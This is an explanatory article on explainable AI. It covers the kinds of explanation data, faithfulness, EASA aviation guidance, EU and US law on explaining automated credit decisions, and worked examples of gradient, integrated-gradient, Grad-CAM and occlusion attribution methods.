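# Explanation data for machine-learning systems: types, purposes and how they are produced

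## What explanation data are and where in a model they come from

Explanation data are information that a machine-learning system, or a tool attached to it, provides to help people understand the system's behaviour. A machine-learning model's numerical settings come from examples instead of hand-written rules. A large model has millions of these settings or more, and even its developers often cannot tell by inspection why it produced a particular output. For example, a bank's model may give only a risk score of 60 for a loan applicant. Explanation data could include which facts about the applicant raised the score, how often similar scores turn out wrong, and what change would have lowered it. This information may come with the score, or someone may work it out afterwards.

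Readers of explanation data include the engineers who build a model, operators such as pilots and doctors who use its outputs in their work, and people affected by decisions made with its help. "End users" here means both operators and affected people.

Research on the subject is called explainable AI, or XAI, and its vocabulary is unsettled, as ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges. That document uses "explainability" as the umbrella term for the property of a system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) defines explainability as the capability to tell people how a system produces its results, and an explanation as the information itself.

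### One input through a small network

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear step, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) write the network as a composition of its layers' functions, f(x) = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1(x), where x is the input and L is the number of layers.

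Suppose an engineer wants to predict the strength of concrete from its cement content c, in hundreds of kilograms per cubic metre, and its age t, in weeks. A toy network for the job, with invented weights, could have two units in its middle layer:

- h₁ = max(0, 2c + t − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, t − c)
- predicted strength = 10 + 3h₁ + 2h₂

A batch with c = 2 and t = 1 gives h₁ = 4. The sum inside h₂ is negative, so h₂ = 0. The predicted strength is 22 megapascals, and if the building site requires 30, the software rejects the batch. Someone can collect explanation data at five places along this route.

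The input is the easiest part to reach, because a tool can change or hide the cement value, run the network again and compare the two outputs without access to the network's internals.

The activations are the units' values for this input, here 4 and 0. They show which parts of the network were active. The second unit, with an activation of 0, contributed nothing to the 22.

The gradient measures how the output changes when an input value changes slightly. Raising c from 2 to 2.1 raises the prediction from 22 to 22.6, a rate of 6 per unit of cement. Raising t by 0.1 instead raises it to 22.3, a rate of 3 per unit of age. These rates hold only near this input. A batch with the same cement and an age of three weeks activates the second unit, and the rate for age becomes 5. In deep networks the rates can become erratic. Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a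 barbell to a well-known image network, and the gradient of its "barbell" score fluctuated far more quickly than the score itself. Much of the machinery in later methods is designed to reduce this noise.

The output score, 22, gives more information than the verdict "rejected" because it also shows how far the batch fell short. Networks that classify inputs work in much the same way. They compute a score for each class, and a rule then picks the highest score or applies a threshold.

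All the rest depends on the training data. In a real network, the weights 2, 3 and so on would come from fitting past batches of concrete, and different batches would have produced different weights. It therefore makes sense to ask which past batches had the most influence on the prediction of 22.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that three research communities have been doing nearly the same thing at different points on this route. One scores input features for their contribution to an output, another scores training examples, and the third scores internal components such as units and layers. All three use the same techniques: changing something and observing the output, taking a gradient, or fitting a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour.

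Not everyone has access to all five places. An outside auditor who queries a lender's model over the internet sees only its inputs and outputs. The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification calls such a system a "closed box" and uses "opaque box" for a model whose workings people cannot follow even with full access. The older phrase "black box" covers both, which hides the fact that disclosure opens a closed box but does little to explain an opaque one. Some explanation methods need access to the gradients or activations, while others use only inputs and outputs and so work with any kind of model.

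### The types of explanation data

| Type | Main place of origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance maps and feature scores | Input, often with the gradient | A heat map brightens the part of an X-ray that raised the score for pneumonia; a bar chart shows that low cement content pulled a strength prediction down |
| Error predictions | Output score, activations or input | A runway detector attaches "80% confident" to its output, or a warning that the camera image is darker than any its developers tested |
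| Activation patterns | Activations | One unit of an image network takes high values whenever the picture contains a wheel |
| Counterfactuals and similar cases | Input and training data | "With 150 kilograms more cement the batch would have passed"; the three past batches most like this one, with their measured strengths |
| Written reasons | Text from the model itself or from a second model | A language model marks a film review as negative and adds that the reviewer called the plot tedious |

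An importance map gives a score to each pixel, region or word, and feature scores do the same for the named columns of a table. Both measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output, which is only defined relative to a reference input, such as a blank image or, for a model that predicts concrete strength, an average batch. In the simplest scheme that Samek and colleagues describe, a feature gets a large score only if its value differs from the reference and the output is sensitive to it. They applied the scheme to a real batch of concrete for which a small network had predicted low strength. Low cement content and below-average age accounted for the prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag, a by-product of iron-making, partly offset them.

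A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that would have produced a different output. Like a feature score, it concerns the input, but it shows a change that would alter the output rather than how much each feature contributed to it.

Error predictions fit the word "explanation" least well. The ISO/IEC draft defines an explanation as reasons put into a form that humans can understand, and a bare confidence figure such as "80%" gives no reasons. EASA nevertheless wants explanations to include an indication of confidence where needed, and asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions for which they guarantee performance. The broader term "explanation data" follows EASA in including error predictions, since a pilot deciding whether to act on an output may find the odds of error more useful than the causes of the output. The confidence figure has to be calibrated,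 so that about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are right.

None of these types describes the world directly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes a feature's contribution to a prediction from the effect of intervening on that feature. If a hospital's model lowers its risk estimate for patients who take a certain drug, a feature score will correctly reflect this even if the drug has no effect. The score is evidence about causes only under assumptions about how the data arose, and developers rarely state those assumptions.

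### One output or the whole model

An output-level explanation, which much of the literature calls "local", concerns one output for one input. A model-level or "global" explanation, which EASA calls "item-level", describes how the model behaves in general. For the toy concrete network, "this batch scored low mainly because it is young" is an output-level explanation, and "predicted strength never falls as concrete ages" is a model-level one.

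Model-level and output-level explanations can look quite different for the same network. EASA's model-level examples include pictures of what a network's filters respond to and inputs that maximize a unit's activation. Its output-level examples include importance maps and simple approximations that hold near one input. Samek and colleagues point out that a model-level explanation may not help with a particular case. Searching for the input with the highest possible score for a class produces a sort of ideal example of that class. An engineer can check whether the example looks sensible, but it does little to explain an ordinary case near the threshold, where some features support the output and others count against it.

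### Post-hoc explanations and models simple enough to read

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. The textbook chapter *Explainability* illustrates this with tools that estimate whether a person will reoffend after release from prison. COMPAS, a commercial tool, is proprietary, but researchers trained a short scorecard on the same data and reached similar accuracy. The scorecard adds up points for five factors based on age at release, number of prior arrests and whether any of those arrests was for a misdemeanour.

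For example, a 26-year-old woman with three prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, scores one point. That is below the threshold, so the scorecard predicts no new arrest. A judge can see from the card, without any extra tool, that sex and race played no part and that it would have predicted a new arrest if she had been 23.

An outsider has to study COMPAS indirectly, for example by collecting its scores for many people and training a readable model, known as a surrogate, to reproduce them. The surrogate might use sex as a factor because it correlates with something COMPAS uses, even if COMPAS does not use sex itself. This can happen even when the two sets of scores match closely.

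Readability depends on size and structure as well as on access. The ISO/IEC draft notes that a structure with millions of parameters is not usually considered intelligible, even if anyone can inspect it. Some designs fall in between and build an explanation into the computation of a larger model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives the example of concept-bottleneck models, which first estimate human-named concepts and then compute the output from them. In computational pathology, where models examine tissue slides, most explanation methods are still post-hoc, need access to the model's internals and explain one case at a time. Whether a developer should prefer a readable model depends on the use.

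### Faithful and plausible

The surrogate that wrongly attributes the model's output to sex is an example of a general problem. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it is true to what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg also want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because there may be no explanation that can meet an all-or-nothing standard.

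If a lender's model bases a refusal on the applicant's postcode but the refusal letter cites low income, the letter is unfaithful, even though it is plausible and may describe a sound reason to refuse. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes a "rationale", which identifies what actually affected the decision, from a "justification", which identifies what would be sufficient to reach it, whether or not it played any part. Under the draft's definition, an explanation may express either one, so a supplier could meet the definition with a letter like the lender's.

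The gap is most visible in the reasons language models write, because these models easily produce fluent text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong. However, a model can give a wrong answer and still explain faithfully how it reached it, which is what an engineer trying to find the error needs.

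An explanation can also be faithful but useless to a reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines systems in which one component turns activations into text and another reconstructs the activations from that text. In principle, the text could use ordinary words with new meanings, so that the second component could reconstruct the activations perfectly but no human could understand the text.

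*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical criterion for whether an explanation is faithful. An observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should make the observer's predictions better. The choice of altered questions matters. For example, a surrogate that uses sex by mistake could predict COMPAS scores well across a typical population and fail only on pairs of people who differ in sex and nothing else. Every test of faithfulness relies on some proxy, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly in a form that would settle whether an explanation is faithful. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), conclusions about faithfulness can vary between tasks and models, and how to validate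 it remains an open problem.

### The loan model

An explanation of a loan decision can show something that the decision itself does not. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their social group. Both get the loan, but the feature scores show that the model gave more weight to debt against one applicant and more weight to income in favor of the other.

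A much smaller loan model is enough to show how the methods work. It has two inputs. Let a = 1 if the applicant has a low income and b = 1 if the applicant has missed a payment; otherwise each is 0. Then

Risk = 10 + 20a + 10b + 20ab,

and the lender refuses anyone who scores 40 or more. Every applicant starts at 10 points. Low income adds 20, a missed payment adds 10, and the final term adds another 20 only when both are present. Those last 20 points belong to neither input alone, so any method that hands out one score per input must find some way to divide them. And because the whole formula is in plain view, a reader can check each method's result against what the model really computes.

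The example applicant has a low income and a missed payment, so a = b = 1. The risk is 10 + 20 + 10 + 20 = 60, and the lender refuses the loan.

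## Deciding who needs an explanation and of what

The applicant who was refused a loan may want to know whether the refusal was a mistake, or what to change before applying again. The engineer who built the loan model may want to know whether the 20 points for combining a low income with a missed payment reflect real defaults or a quirk of the training data. These questions all concern the same score of 60, but answering them requires different data. A developer who starts from a convenient method can easily produce an explanation that doesn't answer the question a person has.

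A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. List the readers, with what each of them already knows and how long they have to read.
2. Write down the question each reader must answer. "Should I abort this landing?" is more useful here than "How does the runway detector work?"
3. Choose the level. A question about one case calls for an output-level explanation, and a question about whether the model is fit for use calls for a model-level one.
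4. Choose the type of data, and check that the reader can answer the question with it.

| Reader | Question | Level | Type of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Does the model rely on something it should ignore? | Model, then output for suspicious cases | Activation patterns; importance maps or feature scores from many inputs |
| Certifier | Does it behave as intended in all the conditions it will meet? | Model | Feature scores from many inputs; error predictions compared with real errors |
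| Accident investigator | Why did it produce this output at that moment? | Output | Importance map and confidence for the recorded input |
| Pilot or doctor | Should I act on this output? | Output | Calibrated confidence; a warning about unfamiliar input; an importance map if there is time to read it |
| Refused applicant | What would get me the loan next time? | Output | Counterfactual |
| Refused applicant | Was the refusal a mistake? | Output | The recorded facts, plus evidence from outside the usual types |

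The applicant appears in two rows because a good answer to one question can be a poor answer to the other. For example, "Without the missed payment you would have got the loan" is useful advice, but not to someone who never missed a payment.

### EASA's two audiences

The clearest official version of this procedure comes from aviation. In Issue 02 of its guidance, EASA starts with four groups: those who develop a system, certify it, work with it in operation, or analyse afterwards what it did, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators. It then merges them into two audiences. Developers, certifiers and investigators largely share an interest in the system's inner workings, because they want to find the model's limits, biases in the model or its data, and regions of the input where the model performs poorly. EASA calls what they need "development and post-operation explainability".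 Pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users need "operational explainability", which should help them anticipate the system's behaviour and understand its decisions while they work.

EASA's objectives for an applicant (the company seeking approval) follow the same order as the four steps. Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. A separate objective covers the list of end users. Under EXP-02, the applicant identifies what each of these people needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and support the case that the system has no unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant documents the methods that meet those needs, at model level, output level or both.

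Under EXP-10, the applicant should characterize end users' need for an explanation of each output that matters to a task. This makes sense because one cockpit system can produce very different outputs. A runway position may need only a confidence figure, while a recommendation to divert to another airport may need reasons.

EASA expects model-level explanations to serve mainly engineers, certifiers and investigators. Output-level explanations can be simpler, so people without machine-learning expertise can use them too. EASA does not prescribe a method, and its examples for image networks are only illustrations. Further objectives cover confidence, input monitoring, data recording and presentation to the end user.

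EASA also treats explanation as secondary to evidence that the model works. It considers explainability impractical without "learning assurance", its term for systematic checks on the data, the training and the resulting performance. For example, an importance map for a runway detector that often misses runways would mostly explain noise.

### How the need changes with autonomy

How much an end user needs to know depends on who makes the decisions. EASA's levels range from better displays, where a human still does everything, to aircraft that fly with no human involvement.

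| Level | Division of work | What the end user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system sharpens what the user perceives, for example with a better display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond what existing equipment provides |
| 1B | The system suggests options, such as an airport to divert to, and the user decides | Enough to support the user's own judgement |
| 2A | The system carries out some tasks automatically towards the user's goal, and the user can override it | Feedback on its decisions and actions, kept short enough to absorb |
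| 2B | User and system share a goal and communicate about how to reach it | Explanations that let them negotiate and argue |
| 3A | The system decides, and a remote user can step in | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | The system acts with no end user | Nothing during operation |

The end user's need for explanations does not rise steadily with autonomy, because a fully autonomous system has no end user. Engineers, certifiers and investigators need explanations at every level of autonomy, and EASA expects the depth of those explanations to depend mainly on how serious a failure would be. The people who certify a fully autonomous aircraft or investigate its accidents would therefore still need explanation data.

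EASA (2026) is revising this scheme. Its proposed Issue 03, released for comment in June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft keeps the division between operational and development explainability. It also describes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system: a remote person can intervene when the system raises an alert, or an independent system can monitor it instead. In the second arrangement, explanation data would go to a system rather than a person, at least initially.

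Binding rules are being developed separately. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) describes NPA 2025-07, a notice published in November 2025, as a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A second notice will link them to existing aviation rules, according to *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale. There, EASA says operational explainability is meant to help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. If regulators applied this standard literally, it would rule out most large neural networks, however good their output-level explanations.

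EASA's lists leave out people who are affected by a decision but do not operate the system. This matters little in a cockpit, where the pilot reads the output. In lending, the same lists would leave out the applicant, though the law fills part of that gap.

### What the law requires for affected people

When a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in February 2025.

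The dispute behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

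The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. For credit scoring, the court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

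A letter like this might be enough for the applicant in the loan model: "We used your income and your payment record. We lend below a risk of 40, and yours was 60. Without the missed payment it would have been 30, and with a higher income it would have been 20." Because the ruling includes the word "actually", a letter that is plausible but unfaithful would not meet its standard.

A company that invokes trade secrecy must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access in each case. The ruling therefore rejects an Austrian provision that, as a general rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

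Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a human makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness. An affected person can ask the organization using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

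It is not clear whether Article 86 already applies. The Act as first adopted set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an account of the original proposal by the law firm Kennedys, describes the delay as covering Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the delay covers only Chapter III, the right is already formally in force. However, Chapter III also contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

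US law on refused credit is older and requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them how to obtain those reasons, whether it used a scorecard or a neural network. It is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must come from factors the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it would puzzle the applicant. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them.

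The commentary also suggests that the lender can pick the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants, and reporting the largest shortfalls. These averages are reference inputs in the sense of the previous section, and the choice between them can change the list of reasons. The method suits a scorecard with separate points for each factor. It offers no obvious way to divide the loan model's 20 joint points between the factors, although with only two factors the letter would probably name both.

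### Why an explanation may not be enough to contest a decision

The CJEU justifies the right to an explanation mainly on the grounds that it lets the person respond to the decision and contest it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard post-hoc explanations do not achieve this. They distinguish contestation from "recourse", in which a rejected loan applicant accepts the refusal as correct and asks what to change. An applicant who contests a refusal believes that they would have repaid the loan and wants evidence that should make the lender reverse the decision.

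Their argument depends on what counts as a mistake. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with the facts x repays. A lender that accepts a certain level of risk lends only if p(x) is above a threshold τ. A refusal is "epistemically incorrect" if p(x) is above τ, so the facts warranted a loan by the lender's own standard. It is "normatively incorrect" if this applicant would have repaid. The lender can't observe p(x) or whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It has only an estimate of p and a record of x that may contain errors.

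Comparing an explanation with common sense can show that a model has made a mistake without showing which decision is wrong, though many scholars have hoped that people could find mistakes this way. In the loan model, an applicant with a low income and one missed payment scores 60 and is refused. A counterfactual shows that an applicant with the same income and no missed payment would score 30 and get the loan. If a single missed payment should make no difference, one of these decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval.

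Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other methods. LIME fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour near one input. The formula might show that asking for a larger loan raises the estimated chance of repayment, which seems backwards. If common sense is right and the formula fits closely enough, some of the model's estimates for nearby inputs must be wrong, but the errors may be too small to change any decision. Anchors are conditions under which the model makes the same decision for nearly all similar inputs. A conflict between an anchor and a sound reason for lending can show that a nearby decision is wrong, though not necessarily the applicant's.

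These results favour the explanations because they assume that the common-sense rule is correct, which it often is not. A lender may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income can be a bad sign if it comes from volatile self-employment. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one in cases similar to an applicant's gives a lender little reason to reverse that applicant's refusal.

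The simplest reason for the lender to reconsider is a wrong fact. If the missed payment belongs to a different person with the same name, b = 0, the risk is 30, and the lender's own model approves the loan. To find such errors, applicants need to see the recorded facts and try corrected values in the model, which the paper calls "what-if" access. The CJEU had already found a right to check one's own data in the opening words of Article 15(1), separate from the right to an explanation.

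Another kind of evidence comes from models the lender could equally well have used. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting values, and different choices can yield models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. This is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose a lender trains ten such models, and six refuse the applicant while four approve. If the facts warrant a loan, six models are wrong, and if they do not, four are. Either way, a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general the bound is

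θ = min(share that approve, share that refuse).

The bound assumes that the recorded facts are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. It applies to a random pick before anyone sees the result, so it is not the probability that a refusal already made is wrong. Still, a 6–4 split would make it hard for a lender to insist that the facts determined the decision.

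Finally, the applicant may have relevant evidence that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, with ideal predictions, using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. In practice, the lender usually has no model that can use the new evidence, so the applicant has to argue that it matters and negotiate with the lender.

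They contend that the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all of this, including information about disagreement between models. The CJEU has not gone that far. A lender could satisfy the court's suggestion about varying the data with a letter showing variations the lender picked, whereas what-if access would let applicants choose their own. The proposals would also burden lenders, who would have to train several models and could reveal commercial secrets by answering queries. The authors reply that a right to contest is close to meaningless without such evidence, and that if a lender cannot supply it, perhaps the decision should not be automated.

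The argument is convincing for disputes about whether a lender applied its own standards correctly, but by design it does not cover objections to the standards themselves. An explanation showing that an applicant's neighbourhood led to the refusal could support a complaint of discrimination even if neighbourhood does predict default. Evidence of any kind also needs a procedure for using it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats an explanation as only a basis for contesting a decision, since success also depends on conditions such as legal safeguards. When a human makes the final decision, the affected person also needs to know how that human assessed the model's recommendation.

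### Using a model people can read

Some of these problems are much easier to solve if people can read the model itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2019) argues that developers should not rely on post-hoc explanations where the stakes are high. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If it matches the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an individual applicant cannot tell which group they are in.

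Rudin also pointed to data errors. By Rudin's count, COMPAS, the reoffending tool from the previous section, uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, most forms will contain at least one mistake. With a short scorecard, a defendant can check every entry, add up the points again and see for free how different answers would change the score. A short scorecard is also far simpler than the formula that the CJEU considered inadequate.

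Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate. For many datasets, a large number of different models perform about equally well, which is also the fact behind predictive multiplicity. If that set of models is large enough, it probably includes a simple one. Developers therefore have a reason to look for a simple model, though they may not find one.

For tables whose columns have clear meanings, the search has often succeeded. The scorecard that matches COMPAS is one example. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) provides another, a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. It adds up one curve for each patient characteristic, plus terms for some pairs of characteristics, like the loan model's term for income and missed payments together. Given a patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one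 who died about 86% of the time. A random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is much harder to read, did so about 85% of the time.

Newer results make the evidence on tables less one-sided. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) describes a large neural network, trained on millions of artificial tables, that outperformed carefully tuned tree-based methods on real tables with up to 10,000 rows. A lender still has to build both a scorecard and a less readable model and compare them on its own data to learn how far the scorecard falls behind and whether the difference is worth the loss of readability.

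Images and language are a much harder case for Rudin's position. A column called "missed payments" means the same thing for every applicant, but the top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a wall in the next. A model has to combine pixels through many layers before it can represent something meaningful, such as a wheel, and nobody can read those layers as they would a scorecard. Nobody can read the billions of weights in a language model that way either, and no readable model comes close to the performance of these models on open-ended text.

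Rudin's response for images is to build part of the explanation into the network. The bird classifier in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Rudin and colleagues, 2019) compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images and adds up the similarities to choose a species. It was about as accurate as comparable ordinary networks. Viewers can follow the final comparison, but the network still computes the similarities from activations that people cannot read, so it may count two patches as alike for reasons no viewer would guess.

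A lender whose data has a few dozen columns should try a readable model before trying to explain an opaque one. The developer of a runway detector has no comparable alternative, and must test whether the explanations accurately reflect how the model works.

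## Marking the image regions or words that drove an output

When a runway detector reports a runway, its developer may want an importance map showing which part of the camera image raised the score. Some methods compute the map from gradients, and others hide parts of the input and run the model again.

### Plain and smoothed gradients

The simplest map of an image is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the score S_c that a network computes for a class c, such as "goldfish", and find how fast it changes with each value in the image I:

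w = ∂S_c / ∂I

A colour pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, so the method computes how fast the class score changes with each value and keeps the largest of the three rates, ignoring their signs. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. The method needs one forward pass, which runs the image through the network, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient for all pixels together. The class score is a better target than the final probability because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

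Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, altered a photograph so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The network classified every intermediate version correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed sharply along the way. They therefore add random noise to the image many times and average the resulting maps:

smoothed map = (1/n) × Σ map(x + noise)

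Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. A map made from 50 copies takes 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. In 200 randomly chosen images, Smilkov and colleagues found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent, but they judged this by eye because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. They also admit that the speckles could be real, since a network might depend on pixels scattered across the picture, and smoothing would then hide that dependence.

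Gradients have a second problem, which smoothing does little to solve. Take a score with one input,

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the input is dark on the map, even though removing it would drop the score to 0. This can happen in a real network when a picture contains more than enough evidence for a class. Noise of 10% of the range from 0 to 2 typically shifts x by about 0.2, much too little to reach the sloped part of the curve.

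### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with levelled-off scores by collecting gradients all the way from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. The score for input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the reference gradually turns into the real input. If the reference is a black image, the photograph gradually brightens from black. In the one-input example with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the score.

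The scores for all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. In the loan model, integrated gradients splits the 20 points added jointly by low income and a missed payment equally between them. Let a and b take any value between 0 and 1, and start from an applicant with neither problem. Along the path a = b = α, the gradient for low income is 20 + 20α, which averages 30, and the gradient for the missed payment is 10 + 20α, which averages 20. These averages add up to 50, the difference between the applicant's risk of 60 and the reference risk of 10. Plain gradients at the applicant's own values would be 40 and 30, which counts the joint points twice.

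Software approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact result, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Developers can easily check the approximation using completeness. If the scores do not add up to the change in output, the sum needs more steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms because they doubted that experiments could distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. One axiom requires an input to get a nonzero score if changing it alone changes the output. Another requires the scores to be the same for any two networks that always give the same outputs, even if their internals differ. They also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain conditions. Other researchers found counterexamples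 to these uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves uniqueness under several sets of axioms. A developer who accepts one of those sets has a good reason to use the method, but still has to choose the reference input.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps can be hard to read, and Grad-CAM produces a coarser picture. It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. In late layers the patterns can be things like ears or wheels. The method, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, has four steps:

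1. Run the image through the network and keep the activation maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for every cell of each map, and average it over the map. The average α_k is the weight of map k.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results.
4. Replace negative values with zero, and stretch the grid over the original image.

In one line, the result is max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).

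Suppose a layer has only two activation maps of two rows and two columns, [4, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 2], where the semicolon separates the rows. The first pattern appears in the top left corner and the second in the bottom right. If the weights are 0.5 and −1, then

0.5 × [4, 0; 0, 0] − 1 × [0, 0; 0, 2] = [2, 0; 0, −2].

Dropping the negative value leaves [2, 0; 0, 0], so the viewer sees a bright top left corner and three dark ones. In the method's calculation, the bottom right corner counted against the class as strongly as the top left counted for it, but it looks the same as the two corners where neither pattern appeared.

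Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values to help the map locate objects. They drew a box around the brightest area of each map and compared it with the object's true position in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error rate was about 60% with this step and 75% without it. Dropping negative values therefore makes sense for finding the dog in a picture, but it is less useful for explaining why the score for "dog" was so low. To answer that question, they reverse the sign of the gradients. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and the map becomes [0, 0; 0, 2], which shows only the evidence against the class. A developer can display the two maps side by side.

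Grad-CAM takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its main weakness is low resolution. For the networks in the original experiments, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covered 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Thin objects such as bicycles can disappear.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with maps made by covering parts of the image. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the regions identically. A sharper gradient-based method had a correlation of only 0.17 with the covering-based maps. Even 0.25 is low, and a developer who switched between Grad-CAM and the covering-based maps would often see different regions highlighted.

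### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion is easier to explain than any gradient method: cover a patch and see how far the score drops. If m_i marks the pixels of patch i, then in the notation of Samek and colleagues its score is

R_i = f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − m_i)),

where ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The network usually identified the dog, but when the square covered its face, the top label changed to "tennis ball".

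The method needs only the model's outputs, but it must run the model once for each position of the square. A square of 64 by 64 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time across an image 224 pixels wide takes 441 runs. The size of the square affects the result. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

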